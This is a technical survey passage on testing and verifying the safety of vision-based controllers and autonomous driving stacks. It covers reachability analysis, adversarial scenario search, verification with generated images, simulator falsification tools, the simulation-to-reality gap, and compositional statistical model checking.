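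The method works with any network or controller whose action depends only on the current state and image. The lidar system that Salay and colleagues studied has a tracker that stores earlier detections, so the method would not suit it unless that memory became part of the state. The simulator must be able to place the vehicle in any state, and the surroundings must either stay fixed or be included as extra state variables. The tube is approximate because it is computed on a grid. Grid points on the runway were 22 cm apart sideways and 1.5 m apart lengthways, and the method would miss a failure confined to the space between them. A vehicle that starts outside the tube is therefore probably safe, but the method doesn't prove it.

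### From three dimensions to eight

The second study used a wheeled robot that crosses an office using a camera and a large image network. The network picks a point to drive towards, and a conventional planner works out the path. The robot's state has five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. The grid had 51 × 51 × 21 × 21 × 21 points, or about 24 million. The computation took 6.5 days, including six for rendering images and running the network. Extrapolating from ten runs, Chakraborty and Bansal estimated that simulating a run from every point would take about 11,000 days.

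Here the researchers computed the states from which the robot reaches its goal without a collision, and examined the rest. The robot clipped table corners and chair legs and tried to squeeze through gaps narrower than itself. It also drove into a glass door and into one wall that the network treated as open floor. After the researchers recoloured that wall to match another, the network chose a sensible point.

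Both studies took about 0.02 seconds per grid point. At that rate, the number of points and the computing time grow as follows:

| Values per variable | 3 variables | 5 variables | 8 variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 9,261 (3 minutes) | 4.1 million (23 hours) | 38 billion (24 years) |
| 101 | 1.03 million (6 hours) | 10.5 billion (7 years) | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ (7 million years) |

A driving scene with only two moving cars needs eight variables, four for each car (two for position, plus heading and speed). Splitting the rendering across a thousand computers would cut 24 years to about nine days, but the finer grid would still be infeasible. Some systems need fewer images than states. The robot's image depends on its position and heading but not on its speed, so 54,621 stored images would have covered all 24 million states. However, the network also takes the speeds as inputs, so it would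 still have had to run at every point.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a neural network that learns V. They trained it on about a million sampled states, penalising outputs that violated the equation above. The network's inputs are the aircraft's three state variables, the time of day and the cloud cover. The computation took about 15 hours, compared with 19 hours for a grid over the same five variables.

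This is only weak evidence that the learned version scales better. The time of day had three values and the cloud cover two, so the extra variables made the problem six times larger, whereas two finely divided variables would make it thousands of times larger. The method also gives no bound on the learned tube's error. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the tube agreed with the earlier grid results, but one network could not learn all five runways they tested, so they trained a separate network for each.

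The study also tested whether the network's errors predict failures. Chakraborty and colleagues marked an image as dangerous when the network's estimate was off by more than a threshold, and compared these marks with the tube. The aircraft recovered from some starting states with large errors but left the runway from some with small errors. Changing the threshold did not fix the mismatch. A compositional search that looks only for large errors would therefore miss small errors that lead to failures.

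The tubes can also supply training data for a safety monitor. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, used 12 tubes to label 240,000 images as safe or dangerous, and trained a classifier to raise an alarm during a run. It caught 90% to 97% of the dangerous images at a time of day absent from its training data. In the 2024 study, the aircraft slowed whenever a similar monitor raised an alarm, and the share of starts that led off the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. Part of this drop may be due to aircraft leaving the runway later rather than staying on it, because the tubes covered only ten seconds and a slower aircraft takes longer to reach the edge.

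### A game against the controller

The tubes above assume that a given state always produces the same image and the same motion. Real vehicles also face disturbances and sensor noise. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, look for failures that depend on both. They write the system as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ),  yₜ = g(xₜ, vₜ),

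where x is the state, u the controller's action, w the disturbance, v the sensor noise and y what the controller observes. They treat the problem as a game in which the controller tries to stay safe and an opponent chooses w and v within fixed limits.

The idea grew out of *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), in which Chou, Sahin and colleagues wanted to avoid trivial failures, such as a slow car cutting in so close that nobody could stop in time. They used the equations of motion to compute the starting states from which some controller could stay safe, then tested real controllers from the edge of that set. The controllers they tested included Comma AI's open-source driving software.

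Yang and Ozay's method has five steps:

1. Compute D, a set of states from which the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. This needs only the equations of motion.
2. Find an observation y that is dangerous whatever the controller does next. For every possible action, some true state that fits y must lead into D under some disturbance.
3. Ask the real controller what it does when it observes y.
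4. Compute all the states that fit y and lead into D under that action.
5. Repeat from step 2 with these states in place of D, moving back in time until the set includes a permitted start.

The method runs the controller only at the chosen observations, so the controller's complexity hardly affects the rest of the calculation.

One example is a vehicle that moves down by 1 unit per step towards an obstacle that spans horizontal positions from 3 to 17. The vehicle can also move sideways by up to 1.2 units per step, and its sensor can misread its horizontal position by up to 1 unit. The controller steers left when the reading is 10 or less and right otherwise.

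Suppose the vehicle starts at 10.5, 14 units above the top of the obstacle. If the sensor reads 9.8, the vehicle steers left to 9.3. If the next reading is 10.2, it steers back to 10.5. After nine misleading readings, it is 5 units above the obstacle and can no longer get around either end. With uniformly distributed noise, this sequence has a probability of about one in two million. Noise alone can cause this crash, and a sideways disturbance only makes it unavoidable sooner.

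The method found failures like this in 21 to 24 seconds for each of four controllers, one of them a neural network. Yang and Ozay also ran S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, on eight of their test cases, including these four. It found a violation in only one, after 1,098 seconds. They call the comparison unfair because S-TaLiRo did not have the equations of motion. In two of the eight cases, the controller was also so slow that S-TaLiRo could run only 50 simulations in one and 100 in the other. The results show that knowing the equations of motion helps, but not that the method would beat a search that also used them.

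In a more realistic case, two self-driving cars approach a junction. Each knows its own position to within 0.25 m and the other's to within 1 m, and the car that would cross first has priority. The method found a run in which the cars are level but each measures itself as ahead, so both accelerate and collide. Dozens of random simulations had not found a collision.

The method found a violation from a permitted start in 11 of 18 randomly generated problems, taking between 5 and 47 minutes. In the other seven, the violation it found began outside the permitted region. When Yang and Ozay repeated the runs from the 11 permitted starts with random noise and disturbances, only 4 of 110 runs failed. Two of the 18 problems had ten state variables, more than any grid could handle, but their motion was close to linear. For such systems, a few flat-sided regions can describe the sets exactly or nearly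 exactly, without a grid.

The method therefore needs a plant with simple equations, or a simple approximation with a known error bound. It also requires a controller without memory, and it can miss failures. For a camera, Yang and Ozay replace pixel noise with a small shift in the camera's position. In a driving simulator, the method took 41 seconds to find a run in which sideways shifts of up to 17 cm made a network steer into a parked truck. This version assumes that images change gradually with position, which Yang and Ozay admit is rarely true of real cameras. A shifted viewpoint also cannot represent glare or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle.

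### Proofs about generated images

A verifier needs a formula for every part of the loop, including the camera. In a 2022 study of the taxiing aircraft, Sydney Katz and colleagues obtained a formula for the camera by training a second network, a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), to imitate it. The cGAN's generator takes the aircraft's state and a few random numbers, called latent variables, and produces an image. The latent variables represent everything else that can change the image, such as the light. Connecting the generator to the controller gives one large network from state to action, and a verifier can calculate bounds on its output.

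These bounds are always somewhat too wide, and the excess accumulates over a run. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, AAAI 2025) identifies two sources of the excess.

**One-step error** arises when the calculation treats the state and action as independent. Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 1, the controller returns u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The next state then lies between 0 and 0.5. A tool that computes the range of u, −0.5 to 0, and adds it to the range of x gets −0.5 to 1, which is three times the true width.

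**Multi-step error** comes from dividing the states into cells and rounding up to whole cells after every step. In Cai and colleagues' braking car example, the cells are 0.6 m long and each control step lasts 0.05 seconds. A car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at less than 0.3 m/s advances by at most 1.5 cm per step. If this takes it just over the edge of its cell, the calculation marks the whole next cell as reachable and starts the next step from there. Repeating this error at every step lets the calculated position advance 60 m in five seconds and reach the obstacle.

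Cai and colleagues reduce the one-step error by composition, building the equations of motion into the network so that the verifier handles state and action together. They reduce the multi-step error by unrolling, which joins two or three control steps into one larger network and rounds to whole cells only at the end. For the taxiing aircraft, the region where it eventually settles shrank from 661 cells with the earlier method to 383 with composition, and to 240 with composition and two-step unrolling together.

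The braking car was harder to verify. One-step analysis proved none of the 10,000 cells safe, two-step analysis proved 384 safe, and three-step analysis proved 2,669 safe. Simulations with generated images found failures in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Lowering the control rate from 20 to 5 decisions a second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because each run then had fewer steps. But it also made the car slightly less safe, increasing the number of cells with failures by 4.4%.

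Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since resolved every cell of this benchmark, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464. The largest gain came from combining forward bounds with a calculation that works backwards from the collision, which proved 3,774 of the cells safe, compared with three for unrolling. The work took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about 43 days on a single high-end graphics processor, for a system with two state variables and images of 32 × 32 pixels.

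Most of the failures would have happened even if the network's perception were perfect, because the car could not have stopped in time. The model car's strongest braking is 7.93 m/s², so from v m/s it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. That is more than the available distance in about 32% of the space the grid covers, and the falsified cells make up 35%.

The benchmark also has a colour version, for which Akinwande and colleagues trained their own image generator. After 550 hours, they had settled over 80% of the cells, and nearly all the others had yet to be analysed. To make verification practical, they replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. They could verify 120 cells with the simpler network in the time it took to verify 10 with the original, although the original's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. Unlike the tubes and the safety game,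 these proofs require full access to the network, and its design largely determines how much computation they need.

### Whether a proof carries over to real images

Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. A proof based on generated images does cover a real run if, at every step, the controller chooses an action for the real image that it would also choose for some generated image of the same state, even if the pixels differ. A tester can check this condition on recorded images, but only for the states and conditions in the recordings.

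The images behind the braking results were not very faithful. Akinwande and colleagues compared them with frames from the driving simulator using a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images. The cGAN scored 0.449 on the greyscale benchmark, while their own generator scored 0.713 with far fewer parameters. According to their paper, the cGAN reproduced the scene's average brightness but lost its structure. Proofs based on the cGAN are therefore weak evidence about how the system would behave with a real camera.

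Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, measured how far runs with generated images differed from runs with the simulator's own images. With their generator, the average difference was at most 0.8% of the state's range on three simple control tasks and 4.45% on a braking car. The cGAN they compared it with was worse on all four tasks, but only slightly worse on the braking car (5.26%). They trained their generator partly to make the given controller react as it does to the original image. This makes the runs more faithful, but the generator would have to be retrained whenever the controller was.

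Researchers disagree about whether to keep the generator's latent variables. Geng and colleagues removed them, arguing that they have no physical meaning and force the verifier to consider images that the camera would never produce. This made their bounds on robustness between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. Akinwande and colleagues object that a generator without latent variables produces only one image per state, so a proof cannot cover changes in the surroundings. They keep a few, each tied to a physical quantity such as lighting. Their approach seems better for a safety argument, but it covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. If the generator's training images include no low trailers, it will not produce any, so a proof based on it would not reveal that a detector misses every low trailer.

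*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates pixel bounds from the shapes and movements of known objects instead of using a learned generator. Its tests used simple simulated scenes, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Cai and colleagues consider geometric camera models unsuitable for complex scenes.

Counterexamples are much easier to transfer from a model to the original simulator than proofs are. A tester who finds a crash with generated images can replay the same start in the original simulator, with its own camera, and see within seconds whether the crash also happens there.

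## Tests of complete driving systems in simulators

The systems in the verification studies have few state variables and small networks. A complete driving system, or driving stack, combines perception networks with software that predicts what other road users will do, plans a path and controls the car. Testers mostly treat the stack as a black box. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) report in *SimFusion* that one test takes from tens of seconds to several minutes in simulators with realistic sensors and physics. At 30 seconds per test, one machine can run 2,880 tests a day, so random sampling would need almost a year on average to find a failure that occurs in one test in a million.

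### Scenes as programs, and simulators in parallel

Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes, and VerifAI is the Berkeley toolkit that searches them. A Scenic program places vehicles and people on a map, gives them behaviour, and can specify any value as a range. For example, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a pedestrian who sets off after 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 m and then hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds. VerifAI picks a value from each range, runs the simulation and measures the robustness. An adaptive search uses the result to pick the next values.

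In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) extended the toolkit to run several copies of the simulator at once and collect the results in one table. They tested it on seven traffic scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA, running each search for 30 minutes. Five parallel processes completed 2.73 to 5.04 times as many simulations as one process, with an average of 3.9. Splitting the work among five processes could not by itself produce a ratio above five. Some scenes end early, so a search that happens to draw more of them completes more simulations.

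The extra simulations also make the estimate of how often a random scene is unsafe more precise. The 95% confidence intervals shrank to 44–61% of their former width, as expected when the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests. A scene counted as unsafe if the centres of two vehicles were less than 5 m apart. This definition is crude, because two cars side by side in lanes 3.5 m wide would count as unsafe without being in any danger.

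An adaptive search gains less than random sampling from extra processors, because it must choose every test in a parallel batch before seeing any of that batch's results. Over 100 tests in batches of five, it can revise its choices 19 times instead of 99. Viswanadha and colleagues averaged their speed-ups over a near-random method and an adaptive one, and counted simulations rather than violations, so their figures do not show how much the adaptive search lost by running tests in parallel.

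On the hard track in the LiteRacer experiment, uniform sampling needed almost three times as many control loops as the simplified RRT, so it could match the RRT's speed by running on about three processors if the tree search could use only one. However, a tree search could extend several nodes at once using slightly outdated results, and an evolutionary search can simulate a whole generation in parallel. Adaptive search therefore gains from more machines, but the speedup is less than proportional to their number.

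### Ranking several requirements

A driving stack has to meet many requirements, which Viswanadha and colleagues rank with a rulebook, a graph whose arrows point from more important requirements to less important ones. Run A counts as a worse violation than run B if, for every requirement on which B has the lower robustness, A has the lower robustness on some more important one. If avoiding collisions outranks the speed limit, a run that overlaps an obstacle by 1 m but obeys the limit is worse than a run that stays 2 m clear but exceeds the limit by 3 m/s. This method compares distances only with distances and speeds only with speeds, so it avoids the problem that a speed limit caused for the braking car's robustness. If neither run is worse than the other, the search keeps both.

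The search divides each variable's range into equal intervals. It favours intervals where earlier tests found violations, and adds a bonus for intervals it has seldom tried. It chooses each variable's interval separately, so it is probably slow to find violations that depend on a particular combination of values.

One test required the driving system to keep 5 m from each of five other vehicles at a junction. With the requirements ranked, the search violated four of the five using one process and all five using parallel processes. Without a ranking, it violated three and four, respectively. When a run counted as a failure only if it broke all five requirements, an adaptive search found no failures, because runs that broke three or four scored no better than runs that broke none. There is only one result for each set-up, so a difference of one requirement could be due to chance. *ScenicRules*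 (2026), a driving benchmark with ranked rules, uses the same sampler, and 30 tests of each of its 227 scenarios were enough to violate every rule at least once.

### Choosing between a cheap and a costly simulator

More processors let a tester run more tests, but SimFusion instead makes some of the tests cheaper. Sorokin and colleagues worked with two driving systems that research groups also use on real vehicles, and paired two simulators for each:

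- For Autoware Mini, a complete stack, the costly simulator is CARLA, which generates lidar data and models physics in detail. The cheap one gives the stack the true positions of all obstacles and uses a simple formula for the car's motion.
- For FrenetiX, a path planner, the costly simulator is BeamNG.tech, which has detailed vehicle physics. The cheap one, CommonRoad, is two-dimensional.

The cheap simulators are 1.8 to 4 times faster. SimFusion decides when to use them as follows:

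1. Run a sample of scenes in both simulators and record whether they agree on pass or fail.
2. Train a classifier to predict agreement from the scene's parameters, such as the speed of a pedestrian.
3. Run an evolutionary search. If the classifier gives a new scene more than an 80% chance of agreement, use the cheap simulator, and otherwise use the costly one.
4. Confirm any failure from the cheap simulator in the costly one.

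The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenes for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly always because both runs passed. In the Autoware Mini scenes, the lightweight simulator detected only 11% of the failures that occurred in CARLA, and only 6.5% of the failures it reported also occurred in CARLA.

The table gives the number of confirmed failures per search, averaged over six searches. The surrogate search replaces some computationally intensive simulations with a model's prediction of the score.

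| Scenario | Time limit | Cheap simulator only | Costly simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 3 hours | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Another car cuts in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Motorway lane change | 6 hours | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the slower simulator alone, averaged over the three scenarios. Surprisingly, little of this increase came from running more tests. SimFusion ran 410 tests per search in the braking scenario, against 360 for the slower simulator alone, and slightly fewer than it in the cut-in scenario. Instead, a larger share of SimFusion's tests failed, about 60% in the braking scenario compared with 20% for the slower simulator. Perhaps the faster simulator's scores, which involve no perception errors, change more smoothly from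 scene to scene and so guide the search better.

Sorokin and colleagues credit the gain to the classifier rather than the use of two simulators, but their control experiment only partly supports this. On FrenetiX, SimFusion found 22% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random. SimFusion found 44 failures per search, so random choice must have found about 36. The more compute-intensive simulator alone found 16, so most of the gain came from mixing the simulators.

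The method also needs training data first, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware Mini. Spreading this time over six braking searches raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. Adding all of it to a single search raises the average to about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the slow simulator alone. These times exclude the runs that confirm failures at the end.

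Testers usually care more about how many kinds of failure a search finds than about the total number of failures. SimFusion also did well on this measure. After the researchers grouped similar failures from all the methods, SimFusion had found 88% to 100% of the groups in each scenario, while searching with the high-fidelity simulator alone had found 60% to 83%. But a pass in the low-fidelity simulator is weak evidence of safety. When the researchers repeated a sample of those passes in the high-fidelity simulator, 20% failed in the braking scenario and 16% failed on FrenetiX.

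For Autoware Mini, the less compute-intensive simulator resembles the first step of compositional falsification because it gives the stack perfect perception. If the stack passes a scene there but fails it in CARLA, the cause may be a perception error. But the two simulators also differ in their physics, so the different results alone are not enough to identify the cause.

### Training a network to generate failures

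A search for individual failures does not show which kinds are likely. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, a type of neural network, to generate failures in realistic proportions. Random noise is added to the training examples in small steps, and the model learns to undo those steps. It can then turn pure noise into new examples. Here each example is a sequence of sensor errors that makes a car crash.

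The car approaches a four-way junction from the south, and one other vehicle comes from the south, north, east or west. At each of 23 steps, the car measures the other vehicle's relative position and velocity, and all four measurements contain a random error. A complete sequence therefore has 92 numbers. Robustness is the smallest distance between the vehicles, and the training loop lowers it gradually:

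1. Draw 256 starting positions and random error sequences, and simulate them.
2. Train the model on all of these runs, and find the robustness value that separates the worst 10% from the rest.
3. Ask the model for new error sequences with robustness between zero and that value.
4. Simulate them, add the results to the data, and lower the cutoff to the worst 10% of the new runs.
5. Train again on every stored run below the cutoff, and repeat from step 3 until the cutoff stops falling or reaches zero.

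Wang and colleagues checked the results by running 771 million random simulations on a computer cluster over three weeks. They compared the model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a normal distribution to the runs closest to failure.

| Other vehicle comes from | Random simulations | Failures among them | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, diffusion model | Failure rate, cross-entropy |
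| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1 in 688,000 | 21.3% | 0% |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 1 in 46,000 | 0.94% | 0.69% |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 1 in 10,800 | 1.60% | 1.38% |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.48% | 1.30% |

The model helped most where failures were rarest. In the south scenario, its sequences caused a crash about 147,000 times as often as random ones, but only six times as often in the north scenario. The north model also took the longest to train, at 90 hours on one graphics card, compared with 16 for the south model. The cross-entropy method took about 32 hours per scenario and had a higher failure rate in the north.

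The model's failures were more varied, though. A coverage score of 1 means that the generated failures include the full variety of the real ones. In the north, the model scored 0.90 and the cross-entropy method scored 0.48. The model's lowest score was 0.43 in the west, where it missed more than half of the variety.

The experiment is easier than testing a full stack because there is only one other vehicle, the car can change its speed but not its path, and each scenario has its own model. Wang and colleagues chose the noise level to produce a reasonable number of failures, so the failure rates are not estimates for a real car. The assumed noise also makes the errors at each step independent, which a real detector's errors often are not. The comparison with random simulation would be infeasible for a full stack, because at 30 seconds per run, the 707 million runs in the south scenario would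 take one machine more than 670 years.

### A campaign against four open autopilots

Engineers can also work out dangerous scenes from a car's braking and acceleration. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) did this for four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones supplied with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. They tested merging, changing lanes, crossing a road at a yield sign, and crossing at traffic lights. In each manoeuvre, the autopilot has to approach carefully and then decide whether to go.

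For example, suppose Apollo is approaching a merge at 10 m/s and is 17.3 m away, exactly its braking distance. If it accelerates, it reaches the merge in about 1.6 seconds. In that time, a vehicle on the main road at the speed limit covers about 36 m, and it needs another 59.5 m to stop. Merging is therefore safe if that vehicle is at least 95.1 m away. If it is closer, Apollo can still stop and wait. Li and colleagues calculated such limits for each manoeuvre and speed, then tested many distances on both sides of them. Every test has a safe response, so the campaign includes none of the unavoidable crashes that compositional falsification removes with its perfect classifier.

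Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27%) revealed a defect. Adding up the results by autopilot gives:

| Autopilot | Tests | Collisions | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | 4,654 | 23 | 1,396 |
| Autoware | 2,269 | 184 | 331 |
| CARLA's autopilot | 3,294 | 395 | 348 |
| LGSVL's autopilot | 4,289 | 803 | 482 |

Most of the other defects were violations at yield signs, where a car either entered the junction while another vehicle was in it or stopped inside the junction. Apollo's software also failed in 667 lane-change tests. Yielding was the hardest manoeuvre, with defects in half of the tests.

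These percentages do not measure how often the autopilots would fail on the road, because the tests cluster around difficult decisions and neighbouring tests tend to fail together. Autoware had no defects in lane changes because it did not change lanes in any of the 381 tests. The specification must require progress as well as safety to expose such overcaution.

Li and colleagues argue that random simulation would have trouble finding such precise situations, but they did not test this. In their tests, all eight of Apollo's merging collisions occurred from a standstill with the other vehicle 90 m away. Apollo waited when that vehicle was 85 m away and merged safely when it was 95 m away, so the dangerous range was at most 10 m wide. Random distances of up to 320 m would fall within this range in about 2% of tests at best, so finding a collision would take around 45 tests or more. Defects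 elsewhere were common enough that random sampling over the same distances would probably have found many of them too.

The campaign mainly tested planning. The simulator gave each autopilot the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles, so the results do not cover errors by the perception networks. Some autopilots also assumed unrealistically strong acceleration or braking, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the value of their results.

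### Whether a simulated failure is real

A simulator may produce failures that never occur on the road, which Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call false alarms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. It may also miss failures that do occur on the road, a problem they call false confidence.

Some simulated failures do not recur when the same test is repeated in the same simulator. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that such "flaky" tests were common across two simulators and five test set-ups. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time among the causes. In CARLA, 31% of a set of benchmark scenes could either pass or fail without any change to the scene or the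 driving system, whereas MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave almost perfectly repeatable results.

Test results that vary between runs can mislead a search, because a single chance pass may steer it away from a dangerous scene. They also undermine meta-planning's method of re-simulating only part of a run, which relies on the first part being identical each time. Repeating every test several times would help, but would use up much of the time saved by a better search. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead prioritizes results on which two simulators agree. This should remove some false alarms, but it cannot remove errors that both simulators share.

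The most direct check is to repeat the test with a real car. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 for their hesitating-pedestrian scenario, using a Lincoln saloon running Apollo and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. They first simulated the car turning right towards the pedestrian 1,294 times. In 2% of the simulations, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which counted as unsafe. They then repeated seven of the simulated tests on a test track, with 23 runs in total.

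Two of the seven tests were unsafe in simulation, and five of their eight track runs (62.5%) were also unsafe, including one collision with the dummy. The other five tests were safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs (93.3%) were safe. The exception was a near miss, with a distance of 1.94 m on the track compared with 5.85 m in simulation. If the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the simulator clearly helped in choosing tests. But with only eight track runs, the true rate at which tests that are unsafe in simulation are also unsafe on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

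The track tests represent the simulations imperfectly because the team had to leave out one group of simulated failures that the equipment could not easily reproduce, and because they started the dummy by hand. When they put the measured timings back into the simulator, the worst gap between the real and simulated paths was still 5 to 11 metres or seconds. Even five simulations with identical settings differed from each other by 1 to 4 on the same scale.

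Fremont and colleagues traced only one of the six unsafe runs to perception. In that run, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. They attributed another run to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and four to planning, where Apollo switched between yielding and overtaking. Compositional falsification that looked only for errors in the perception network would have missed the other five.

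A newer experiment shows that transfer can be much worse. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the tests in a simulator built to match. They tested a network that steers directly from camera images and a conventional system that detects obstacles by lidar. In two intermediate set-ups, the real car moved but received either entirely simulated sensor data or real sensor data with virtual objects added (mixed reality). The table gives the number of failed runs.

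| System and test | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, same obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator was wrong in all three cases. In one it produced a failure that did not occur on the real car, and in the other two it missed failures that did. When the obstacles stood on straight stretches of the first track, neither system failed in any set-up. The researchers then gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles instead of its own detections. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded, which showed that perception had caused the real failures. This replacement is the same idea as the perfect component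 in compositional falsification, and here it worked on a physical car.

Mixed reality matched the real results much better, but each test still runs in real time and needs a real vehicle and enough space to drive it. Track tests with full-size cars are slower still. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their scenario, and another half day for around 25 runs. A search like SimFusion's can report more failures than that in one afternoon, so testers can confirm only a few of them on a track.

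Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and 76% of them propose ways to reduce it. Only 61 of the studies report more than one kind of measurement, such as both the realism of the sensor data and the car's behaviour. More realistic images do not by themselves show that a test would have the same result on the road.

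## Direct measurements of decomposed and whole-system analysis

The experiments closest to a direct comparison do not use the algorithm of Dreossi and colleagues. Most of them estimate the probability that a system meets its specification, or calculate a lower bound on it, and only two search for counterexamples. They also differ in what they split. Compositional falsification splits a system by component, whereas splitting by scenario keeps the system whole and divides its journey into pieces, such as a straight road followed by a junction. A saving from one kind of split is therefore not evidence of a saving from the other.

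### Cutting a drive into pieces

*Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) simulates a car that uses a camera to follow another car and must stay 5 to 15 m behind it. The leader drives up to a junction, then turns left, goes straight or turns right, past a box that can confuse the follower's image processing. The baseline simulates the full drive every time. The compositional version simulates the approach, stores the cars' positions and headings on arrival, and starts all three junction scenarios from those states.

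This is one of the two studies that search for counterexamples. Averaged over ten searches, the compositional version found one in over 50% fewer simulator steps than the whole-system version. About one run in ten at the junction broke the specification, so the searches were short and their average is imprecise. The compositional version also needed fewer steps in a second case study and with both random and Halton sampling, so the saving is probably real. Neither version used robustness to guide its search.

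Yalcinkaya and colleagues also estimated the probability that the follower keeps its distance. The compositional version used 383 short runs and the baseline 639 long ones, which works out to 3.85 times fewer simulator steps. However, both stopped when the cars' final positions had settled into a stable pattern, and by then the baseline's estimate was more precise, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points compared with 2.1 for the compositional version. The baseline would have reached 2.1 points after roughly 250 runs, so the speed-up at equal precision is about 1.5.

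The method combines the pieces by multiplying their probabilities. The follower kept its distance in every approach and in 91%, 90% and 88% of the three kinds of junction run, so the estimate for the whole drive is 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.90, compared with 0.88 from the baseline. Multiplying works only for memoryless specifications, which a tester can check at each moment from the current state alone.

### Reweighting and joining the traces

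Suppose a requirement allows a car at most one near-stop per drive. A car that nearly stops once on the straight and once at the junction passes on each piece but fails overall, and multiplying the two pass rates would miss this. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such requirements by using a monitor, a small state machine that records the relevant history. The monitor for this example has three states: no near-stops so far (q₀), one near-stop (q₁), and two or more near-stops (q₂, a violation).

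They also simulate each type of road on its own, from its own range of starting states, and keep the traces for later use. The difficulty is that cars arriving from a straight road may enter a junction at different speeds from the cars in the stored junction runs. The method corrects for this by importance sampling, which gives more weight to the stored runs whose starting states are common among arriving cars. For a straight road S followed by a junction X, the probability that the monitor ends in state q′ is

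μ(q′) = Σ_q μ_S(q) × (1/N) Σᵢ 1{run i takes the monitor from q to q′} × o_q(xᵢ)/ι(xᵢ).

Here μ_S(q) is the probability that the monitor is in state q at the end of the straight, N is the number of junction runs, and xᵢ is the state in which run i starts. The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The last fraction is the weight. Its numerator o_q is how common the starting state is among cars that leave the straight with the monitor in q, and its denominator ι is how common it is in the stored junction runs. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of runs that end in q′ instead of by N. Without weights, that average would always be 1, so this is presumably a slip.)

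For example, suppose 80% of cars finish the straight without stopping and 20% stop once. The share that reach the junction slowly is 10% among cars that did not stop and 70% among cars that stopped. Half of the stored junction runs start slow and half start fast, and no car stops twice within one piece.

| Speed entering the junction | Stored runs | Runs with a stop | Weight after no stop | Weight after one stop |
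| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 500 | 300 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 |
| Fast | 500 | 100 | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 |

Only a car that has already stopped once can break the rule at the junction. Its chance of stopping again is (300 × 1.4 + 100 × 0.6)/1,000 = 0.48, so the probability of a violation is 0.2 × 0.48 = 9.6%. Without the weights, that probability would be 8%. Multiplying the pass rates of the two pieces would give no violations.

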